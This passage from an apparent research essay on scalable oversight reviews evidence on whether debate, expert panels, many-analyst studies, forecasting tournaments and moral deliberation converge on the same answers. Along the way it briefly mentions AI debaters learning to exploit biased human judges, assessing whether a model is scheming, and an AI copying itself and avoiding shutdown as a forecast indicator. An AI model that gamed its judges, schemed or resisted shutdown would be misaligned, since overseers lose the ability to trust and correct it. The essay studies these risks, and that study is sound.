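The human judges in Carro and colleagues' basic debate condition moved closer together. Before the debate, 61.7% of those with the true general belief chose the right narrow statement, compared with 20.0% of those with the false belief. Afterwards the figures were 70.2% and 44.4%, so the gap narrowed from 42 points to 26. However, the second group still did worse than chance, and neither group's change was statistically significant after correction.

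Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had tried this with beliefs people hold more strongly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated over three rounds and the judge could ask questions. In another 448, a single copy acted as a consultant.

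After debates, the mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% and the sceptics' from 62.0% to 69.0%. After consultancies, the mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, while the sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. The mainstream judges seem to have been easier for a lone consultant to mislead. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of their final answers were right, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics.

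After debate, the two groups with opposed beliefs were about equally accurate, at 71.1% and 69.0% correct, but they had been about equally accurate before it too. With those final scores, they could differ on as few as 2% of the claims or as many as 60%, and they would differ on 42% if their errors were unrelated. A claim-by-claim comparison of their verdicts is needed to tell whether debate made the groups agree more or just made each group right about a slightly larger, and different, set of claims.

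Debate improved the judges' sense of how much they knew, but not by enough to make their confidence very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Biased human judges can weaken debate, because capable debaters may learn to exploit the bias.

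Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found smaller gains over consultancy. It also found that debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly when the judges had the same information as the debaters.

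Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation. They used programming problems and grid puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

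In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges checked the answer less often once a critic had joined, treating its objection as testimony to be summarized. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But their result suggests that the argument from checkability leaves out a requirement that the procedure make somebody carry out the check. Adding another expert opinion can apparently make that less likely.

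### Errors in the answer key

All these accuracies are measured against answer keys, which themselves depend on somebody's judgment. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources but did not have experts verify them. Audits show that benchmarks can contain many errors even when experts are involved from the start.

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days to solve. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before its release. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, also commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors needing correction in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these errors were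 real.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update released that June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, for a total of 42%. The two reviews may have counted different things as errors, and the first covered only a sample. Still, two careful checks of the same benchmark gave estimates that differed by a factor of eight, even though answers in mathematics are about as determinate as they get.

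A defender of the confined view can reasonably cite this episode as support, because nobody had to choose between schools of mathematics. When reviewers find a mistake in a calculation, other mathematicians can repeat the calculation and will normally agree. For example, the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* objected that the first sample problem made no sense as written. The problem's author agreed that the statement had contained a nonsensical formula and said it had since been fixed. It is hard to imagine a debate or a panel reaching a different conclusion.

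Other faulty questions can produce disagreement even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose the problem is to count the ways to paint the faces of a cube using at most two colours. The answer is 64 if each face has its own label, and 10 if two paintings count as the same whenever one can be rotated into the other. A student who studies the problem for three months won't discover which count the author meant, and a debate won't settle it either. Once the author adds a sentence saying whether rotated paintings count as the same, every competent solver will agree.

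Before that sentence is added, a defect in the question may lead different procedures to different answers. The disagreement looks like indeterminacy, but a developer can fix the question without choosing between procedures. Epoch AI's changelog counts corrections and removals without sorting them by cause, so the 42% figure doesn't separate wrong answers from ambiguous questions.

Carro and colleagues' general statement about bioprinting may be ambiguous. It says that 3D printing has enabled "the artificial fabrication of human organs", and they count it as true. A participant thinking of printed tissue would agree, but one thinking of a transplantable heart or kidney could reasonably call it false. The researchers would have classed the second participant's belief as erroneous, when the disagreement might be about what counts as fabricating an organ.

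### Grading proofs

A study of proof grading shows in more detail what disagreement remains when judges have a correct solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. Human experts had graded each attempt from 0 to 7. Grayzel gave three inexpensive language models the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, and asked for a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass.

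The three models' scores can be combined into one verdict in several sensible ways. A majority vote matched the human pass or fail on 86.3% of the proofs. A stricter rule, which passed a proof only if all three models did, matched on 87.9%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

The published precision and recall imply that the majority rule passed about 418 proofs and the unanimous rule 310. Every proof that passed unanimously also passed by majority, so the rules disagreed on about 108 proofs, more than a tenth of the total. Human graders had passed around 46 of those and failed around 62. The two rules made different kinds of mistakes at nearly the same rate, so a developer choosing between them would have to decide whether it is worse to reward a bad proof or reject a good one.

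Grayzel found a smaller disagreement by running another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 of the proofs at two settings, one of which let it reason about four times as long as the other. The model matched the human graders on 84.0% of the proofs at each setting, but its verdicts differed between settings on ten proofs.

Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-grade 40 of the 121 proofs on which the unanimous rule and the human graders disagreed, without showing it either side's verdict. It agreed with the models 18 times and with the humans 22 times. According to its explanations, it usually accepted the outline of the argument and based its grade on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

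The grading scale caused part of the disagreement. In 45 of the 121 cases, the models passed a proof that the human had failed, and in 32 of these the human had given it a 4 or a 5, scores the models could not give. A model that judged a proof mostly right but with a gap had to round down to 1 or up to 6, and a 6 was a pass. So a human and a model could agree on a proof's strengths and weaknesses and still produce opposite training labels.

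The re-grading is suggestive rather than conclusive, since it covered only 40 cases and used yet another model with the same restricted scale. It doesn't show that there is no fact about whether a proof is valid. A proof assistant might settle whether a fully written-out proof is valid. But some of these disagreements are about marking rather than mathematics, such as how many marks to deduct for an unproved citation. That depends on a convention, which the organizers of a competition can announce in advance.

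This partly supports the confined view, because the disputes that remain when graders have a reference solution seem to involve standards as well as facts. It also makes the view less promising in practice. Proof grading is about as close to a crisp task as natural language allows, yet the label still depended on which scores were available, how they were combined and what the grader considered obvious. People can agree on each of these choices, but only after someone notices that there is a choice to make.

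### A sample with the hard cases left out

Calculating accuracy requires an answer key, so the studies used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues made an identifiable true answer one of their criteria for choosing topics. They note that politically polarized topics often lack one, and they left subjective questions for a separate paper. Rahman and colleagues required claims that could be checked against reliable sources, and Elasky and colleagues chose tasks that a program could score.

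Selecting only questions with accepted answers removes most of the cases on which the confined and pervasive views disagree. A question usually has an accepted answer because at least one procedure has already settled it to experts' satisfaction, and questions on which careful people keep disagreeing tend to be left out. If 700 of 1,000 technical questions are settled and 300 produce persistent disagreement, a benchmark drawn only from the 700 could show every good procedure converging. The result would be the same whether there were 30 unsettled questions or 3,000.

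So even perfect agreement on these questions would not show that procedures converge elsewhere, and the human judges' poor accuracy does not show that they diverge. Most of the judges were amateurs with only a few minutes, whereas the confined view is about well-resourced procedures. A reviewer who spends three months on ten papers might do far better than someone who has just read six hundred words about supersonic aircraft.

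Known answers also give a developer a reason to reject a procedure. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% while their accuracy slipped. Debate raised confidence less, from 58% to 68%. Without the answer key, a developer who relied on the judges' confidence would have preferred consultancy.

One remedy is to test procedures on questions with known answers and use the best one on the rest, but this assumes that a procedure's accuracy carries over. Carro and colleagues found a hint that debate's benefits do. People who read a debate and then answered a related question finished with 58.4% correct, about the same as people asked about the debate itself, but that figure was not reliably better than chance.

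Grayzel's results are less reassuring. When he repeated the experiment on a second collection of competition proofs, graded by experts on the same seven-point scale, the three models reversed order in how closely they agreed with human graders, after correction for chance. Assessing whether a new model is scheming differs from grading an olympiad proof far more than the two collections differed from each other, so a ranking based on proofs may not hold for that task either.

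## Do experts converge on factual questions that cannot yet be checked?

Benchmarks leave out questions that experts haven't settled, so evidence about whether experts converge on them has to come from elsewhere. Two theorems specify conditions under which disagreement should end. In some studies, many experts worked on the same open question, sometimes with the same data and sometimes with months to argue about it.

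In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who have the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and who update by Bayes' rule can't knowingly disagree, even if they see different evidence and don't share it. If their updated probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, the two numbers must be equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that, if there are only finitely many things either person could have observed, they can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing and revising their probabilities.

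Experts on a panel who share their verdicts but not their reasons could agree without using all their evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed and two people each see a different one. Each puts the chance that the coins match at 50%, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known whether the coins matched.

Aumann's theorem fits the company's reviewer fairly well in one respect, because she has the same prior whether she studies the ten papers alone or judges a debate about them. If she reasoned perfectly, the versions of her in these two situations would agree after comparing verdicts for long enough. The twelve members of a panel, by contrast, may not share a prior.

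*Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, does not assume a common prior. It considers two people who can start with very different beliefs but watch the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. Neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks could happen. Under these assumptions, both should be certain that their predictions about the rest of the stream will eventually become almost identical.

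The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement takes. It also concerns predictions about the data, so it covers a hidden fact only if the data would eventually reveal it. If a scheming model and an honest one would behave identically in every test the company can run, two people could agree about the next test result and still disagree about whether the model is scheming.

### How much evidence does it take?

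Suppose one person gives a claim a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by three. The first person's odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%, and the second person's go from 9:1 to 27:1, or about 96%.

| Evidence for the claim | Person who started at 10% | Person who started at 90% |
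|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 96% |
| 100 to 1 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.1% | 99.99% |

Both people reason perfectly in every row, so more careful reasoning would not bring them closer. They are still 71 percentage points apart after the weak evidence, but both are above 99% after the strongest. Convergence therefore depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the quality of the reasoning, and an idealization procedure that improves only the reasoning may leave a large gap.

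This matters because the company deploys a model only if the probability of scheming is below 1%. If the ten papers favour "not scheming" by 100 to 1, a reviewer who started with a 10% chance of scheming ends at 0.1% and approves the model, while one who started at 90% ends at 8% and rejects it. At 1,000 to 1, both reviewers approve it.

People may also disagree about the strength of the evidence. Suppose each of the ten papers, taken alone, favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1. If the papers are independent, together they favour it by 1,024 to 1. If they all rest on one assumption, the whole set may be worth little more than a single paper. Of two reviewers who both began at 50%, one who treated the papers as independent would put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%, and one who counted them as a single paper would put it at about 33%.

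### Many teams, one dataset

*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams of researchers whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. All the teams used the same records, which covered 2,053 players, 3,147 referees and 146,028 player-referee pairs, but each team chose its own method.

The teams estimated odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for the darkest-skinned players as for the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine didn't. If a developer had asked two randomly chosen teams for a yes-or-no label, the labels would have differed 44% of the time.

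But the estimates were closer together than this suggests. Twenty-four of the 29 lay between 1.02 and 1.48, and no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The largest estimate, 2.93, was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Two teams got the same estimate, 1.28, but only the one with the narrower interval counted it as significant. A good part of the split between 20 and 9 comes from sorting similar estimates into significant and non-significant.

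The results of the teams with the most statistical expertise varied about as much as the others', and peer ratings of the analyses didn't explain the spread either. Silberzahn and colleagues also asked the team leaders four times how likely they thought the effect was, on a scale from −2 to +2. Their answers diverged as they worked with the data, with the standard deviation rising from 0.84 when they signed up to 1.20 when they submitted their final analyses. After an email discussion of everyone's results, it fell to 0.70, only slightly below where it had started.

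The discussion uncovered a problem with the adjustments ten teams had made for a player's club or league. The records listed only where he played when the data were collected, but the red cards came from his whole career. One team leader found that these adjustments might explain some of the non-significant results. The organizers let the ten teams decide whether to keep them, and several did.

By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that there was a positive relationship with an unknown cause. They were much less willing to attribute it to biased referees. The data couldn't rule out other explanations, such as differences in how the players behaved, so that part of the disagreement was due to unresolved evidence.

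Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams used survey data from 31 countries and ran 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter indicated that immigration reduces support, and 17% indicated that it increases support.

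The teams drew 89 conclusions, since some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. In 54 they rejected the hypothesis, in 23 they supported it, and in 12 they held that the data couldn't be used to test it. Two conclusions picked at random would differ 55% of the time.

Breznau and colleagues catalogued the teams' decisions, expertise and prior attitudes, but these factors left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Even the share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Researchers evidently disagreed about how to interpret a given set of results, as well as about how to produce them.

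All the teams took part in an online deliberation after running their main analyses, and they could revise their work after seeing everyone else's results. No team chose to, though some had to change their results because the organizers found coding mistakes. The lack of voluntary revisions may be weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments were, since the organizers had promised everyone coauthorship whatever their results, and revising would have meant more work for no reward.

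Experts sometimes agree more than this. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* compares 38 groups' analyses of brain data recorded with near-infrared light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about one dataset, but only 58% confirmed another hypothesis that earlier research strongly supported.

### Were the teams answering the same question?

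Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reanalysed the red-card data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), and blamed the spread in the teams' results mainly on a vague question. The question could mean either whether darker-skinned players simply receive more red cards, or whether a referee would treat a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned player differently for the same foul. The second reading requires adjustments that the first doesn't, such as for a player's usual position. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined the quantity precisely and worked out which adjustments it required, their results varied only within a narrow range.

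Engzell (2023) makes a similar criticism of the immigration study in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. He notes that the teams had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering areas from jobs to housing, and could compare countries with one another or follow each country over time. He thinks it would have been remarkable if so many different hypotheses had given the same result. He adds that most estimates were close to zero, and that the earlier study behind the project had reported a similarly broad range on its own.

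*Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke 2023) accepts his advice about specifying hypotheses carefully, but explains that the aim was to recreate a common situation in social science rather than to find the best possible test. In that situation, researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. An overseer is often in this position too, since "Is the new model safe to deploy?" is at least as vague as the question about immigration.

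If analysts disagree only because the question is vague, they should agree when it is precise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested something close to this with AI agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate. For the red-card data, this was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The agents still had to decide how to clean the data, what to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs on three datasets, 3,303 passed an audit by another AI model.

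The runs that passed still reached different conclusions. On a dataset about television news and political opinions, they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Some of this spread was deliberate, because some agents were told to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical instructions and the most confirmation-seeking ones. But on two of the datasets, including the one about red cards, different language models also diverged substantially when given the same instructions.

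Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around that team's original answer, so for this team, at least, a fully specified method left little room for disagreement. Agents given another team's method might well have clustered around a different number. A company can probably get agreement by writing a detailed enough specification, but whoever writes it then makes the choice on which the procedures would otherwise have differed.

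*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports an experiment that turned out to include both sharp and vague questions. In it, 150 AI agents analysed ten years of trading in one American stock-market fund and estimated six trends. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas a similar study with human teams took about 27 years of work.

One of the six trends was in trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but within each group of agents that range was at most 0.25 points. Auspurg and Brüderl's explanation therefore accounts for almost all of the disagreement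 about this trend.

It works less well for the trend in market efficiency, where sorting the agents by their main choice of measure barely narrowed the spread. Many agents used autocorrelation, which describes how far one price change predicts the next. Those that took its absolute value typically found a rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept its sign found a fall of 0.6%. Gao and Xiao call this a purely computational choice, but the disagreement may still come from a vague question. If autocorrelation went from −0.10 to −0.12, its signed value fell while its absolute value rose. An analyst who knew which of these counted as a change in efficiency would know which to report.

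Other choices are so small that nobody thinks to specify them in a question. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), language models wrote code for one data-analysis task, and their programs broke ties differently when sorting records, so different records counted as first occurrences. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses didn't fit a list of known choices, and that one unlisted decision shifted a conclusion. The hard part is noticing such a choice. Once someone does, people can usually agree on a rule for it or show that it makes no difference.

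Vagueness explains a lot of the spread, and almost all of it in the best cases. The rest seems to come largely from choices that analysts could discuss and settle if they knew about them. That favours the confined view in principle, but a developer who only asks a clearer question should still expect some disagreement.

### Agreement by copying

Gao and Xiao also tried to make their agents agree. Each agent first received written reviews from other agents. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure in response, the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports, which cut the spread by 80% to 99% within the groups that converged on a measure.

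This apparent success was mostly imitation. On the question about volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to counting shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found good reasons to prefer one measure, they would hardly have switched in both directions. The panels of identical AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had reached agreement in much the same way.

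Agents can also agree from the start because they share a habit. All 150 fitted the same general kind of trend line, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents from another company, 34 counted shares. A developer who had used only those agents would have seen nearly all of them agree and might never have learned that the question was ambiguous.

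Their second experiment was closer to a comparison of admissible procedures. For each of ten published studies, one agent listed alternative ways to analyse the data, another removed the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result, and a third ran the rest. In eight of the ten studies, at least 70% of the valid analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect, taking the higher figure where a study had two. Only two studies had a majority of valid analyses that both agreed with the published direction and found the effect statistically significant. Journals tend to publish significant results, so it isn't surprising that many results became weaker on reanalysis. Still, the valid analyses agreed more about the direction of an effect than about the strength of the evidence for it, and a safety assessment needs both.

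### Forecasters who argued for months

The forecasting studies used more precise questions and gave people more time to talk. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held over several months in 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and eventually superforecasters and experts worked together. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

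After months of discussion, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group had moved far towards the other. The experts weren't a random sample of AI researchers, so the 3% figure may not represent the view of the field.

FRI then tried a more concentrated version, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read and discussed each other's arguments. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

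The researchers found moderate evidence that participants had engaged with the arguments and understood them. The two groups seemed to have different worldviews. Sceptics tended to expect major changes to take a long time, and wanted strong evidence before accepting such an unusual claim. The worried participants thought that building something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. However, the groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group's median probability that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that period was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

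This disagreement differs from the one in the red card study, where team leaders' beliefs at registration had no significant relationship with the effects their teams later reported. The forecasters' disagreement seems to come mostly from their initial beliefs, because no dataset was strong enough to overcome them.

The groups' starting medians give a rough idea of how strong the evidence would have to be. If those medians belonged to two individuals, the worried person's odds of catastrophe would be 1 to 3 and the sceptic's 1 to 999, a factor of 333 apart. Evidence strong enough to raise the sceptic to 25% would take the worried person past 99%. Weaker evidence, a little over 33 to 1 against catastrophe, would bring both below 1%. An eight-week discussion of arguments that most participants had probably already heard is unlikely to supply evidence of either strength.

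The right probability to assign today might be indeterminate, as it might be for the question of whether a new model will deceive its users. We can't use FRI's results to distinguish that indeterminacy from a disagreement that more evidence or a better argument would end.

### Why does science converge?

Some alignment researchers are encouraged that scientists have repeatedly come to agree on truths that nobody could verify at first, and think developers might be able to copy whatever made this possible. On this account, outcome signals explain much of the agreement. Some ideas predict experimental results or solve practical problems, and others fail, whatever the experts thought of them beforehand. Markets can reward ideas earlier, because investors will pay now for an idea they expect to work later. Developers could imitate this by training AI systems to forecast outcomes, then rewarding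 them for ideas that change the forecasts.

The same researchers put less trust in peer review alone. People who need their colleagues' approval can learn to write papers that win it, and many published findings, particularly in psychology, have failed to replicate. Debate has a similar weakness because debaters compete for a judge's approval.

Continental drift shows how an outcome signal can bring experts to agree. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had moved, partly because their coastlines, rocks and fossils matched across oceans. Most geologists remained unconvinced for decades. In the 1960s, surveys found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the ridges in the ocean floor, as expected if new rock had been spreading outwards from the ridges while the Earth's magnetic field reversed from time to time. Most geologists changed their minds within a few years. Better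 reasoning about Wegener's evidence might have persuaded some sooner, but the stripes were much stronger evidence than anything he had.

Outcome signals can't explain all convergence among experts, since mathematicians agree about theorems without doing experiments. But mathematicians can check proofs, so the previous section covers most of their questions. Philosophers have no experiments and few proofs, and they have converged much less.

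For an outcome to narrow a disagreement, the two sides must also have differed on how likely it was. FRI asked its worried and sceptical participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by an independent evaluator that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI estimated that learning whether this happened would close the gap between the groups by about 5% on average, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. The groups disagreed about the end of the century, but their expectations for the next few years were too similar for events to show quickly which group was right.

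Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to a follow-up by FRI, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high, which makes the result about as strong as the weak evidence in the table of priors. The result is evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and bears only indirectly on whether AI will cause extinction. Developers may have even fewer informative outcomes when judging whether a particular model is scheming.

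### Slow agreement and no agreement

These results give some support to the pervasive view. Experts with the same data gave different yes-or-no answers about half the time, and experts discussing AI risk still disagreed widely after weeks or months. Sharing facts resolved some disagreements, as the confined view predicts, but mainly where someone had found a specific fault in a method or an ambiguity in a question.

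But the procedures were modest compared with the idealized ones scalable oversight aims for. The red-card analysts discussed their results by email, and Bertran and colleagues gave each AI agent at most an hour. FRI's participants spent longer, but they were arguing about what would happen over the rest of the century and had no way to run a decisive experiment. FRI also picked its 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study can't measure how often experts disagree on ordinary technical questions.

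The studies therefore show that experts can converge slowly on factual questions, which is weaker than showing that their idealized judgments would never converge. A survey of geologists in 1930 would have found stubborn disagreement about whether the continents had moved, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the question had no answer. For a company that has to label its training data this month, slow convergence can be nearly as inconvenient as none, but the company can still try to speed it up, for example by paying for an experiment whose result the two sides predict differently.

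## Does reflection settle contested values, and how often do technical tasks depend on them?

No experiment can tell the company whether its medical chatbot should put candour before kindness. If the procedures still give different answers when they all include every relevant fact, the only remaining option is longer reflection. On the confined view, longer reflection will fairly often fail to settle contested values. The view also assumes that developers can mostly keep technical work separate from those values, so the divergence does little harm there. Either claim could be wrong, since reflection might lead people to agree on values, or values might affect the answers to questions that look purely technical.

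### Moral judgments that depend on the order of the questions

Carlsmith argued that the outcome of reflecting on values may depend on the path the reflection takes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested a modest version of this claim by giving some famous dilemmas to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

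In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. A third version replaces the push with a lever that drops the victim onto the track. Each participant rated the switch case and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

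People who saw the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average, and people who saw it second rated it 4.2. Since 4 means neither good nor bad, the order moved the average verdict from mildly good to mildly bad. The average rating for the push case changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

Half of the participants were told to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the researchers encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers were no less affected by order than other academics, even when they claimed expertise on these dilemmas or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave their two cases the same rating when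 the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second, so the order must have determined the answer for roughly three in ten of them.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves no one. When the options were worded in terms of how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 79% when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would die.

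These differences might shrink if people had longer to think. Ninety-eight seconds is far less than the three months the company could give its reviewer, and nobody showed the participants how the order or wording had swayed them. Someone who saw both descriptions of the disease side by side would presumably want to give the same answer to both. But knowing that the descriptions are equivalent wouldn't help her decide whether to gamble.

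General principles seem more stable than verdicts on cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. About 60% said it was, whichever case they had seen first. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the order of the cases had made a 16-point difference on this question. In the new experiment, philosophers' views on a different principle also depended on whether they had seen the push or the lever. A developer who asks the reviewer for principles instead of verdicts may get steadier answers, but I wouldn't count on it.

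The study supports only part of the confined view's claim about values. It shows that careful people's moral verdicts can depend on things they would consider irrelevant, but it included no technical questions, so it doesn't show that moral verdicts are less stable than technical ones. The teams that analysed the red-card and immigration data disagreed on questions of fact about half the time.

### What changes when people deliberate?

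Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied groups instead of individuals. They built a mediator from language models and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments, usually in groups of five.

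Each member of a group privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked a winner by simulating an election. The members then ranked the drafts themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for them to rank. The members also rated their own positions before and after the session.

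Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. A company convening a panel could reasonably use either format, since both expose members to opposing views. But one leaves the panel more united, so even the amount of disagreement about values depends partly on the procedure.

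The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine value questions, so the assembly resembles one procedure run many times. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions. The last two columns of this table give the chance that, of two randomly chosen participants, one would agree with the proposal and the other would not.

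| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Chance of differing before | Chance of differing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | 48% | 38% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | 48% | 50% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | 49% | 49% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | 35% | 26% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | 38% | 32% |

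Disagreement fell on prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, where most people had agreed from the start. On asylum and national pride, a minority view became a narrow majority view, and participants stayed about as divided as before. If individual groups became more united on those two questions while the assembly as a whole stayed evenly split, different groups must have settled on different answers. The published averages don't show whether this happened, but it would be a problem for a company relying on one panel of twelve.

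Views on Brexit didn't change. The analysis of individual questions was exploratory, and the evidence was weaker for the last three rows of the table than for the first two. The assembly also heard no expert testimony, which might have changed more minds.

In a deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads briefing materials, discusses an issue in moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. Fishkin, Christian List and two colleagues reported in 2013 that participants in several of these polls became more likely to arrange the options along the same scale, such as from least to most public spending, but did not generally agree more about which option was best. The shift toward a shared scale was larger on issues that had received less public attention.

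Deliberation therefore seems to help most when people haven't thought much about an issue or misunderstand what the other side is weighing, and least when they have already taken sides in public life. In the medical chatbot example, a panel might come to agree that the choice is between candour and kindness, and that a blunt answer is wrong for a patient who hasn't asked for one. The panel might still disagree about whether to give a blunt answer to a patient who has asked for it.

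### Does accepting a hypothesis require a value judgment?

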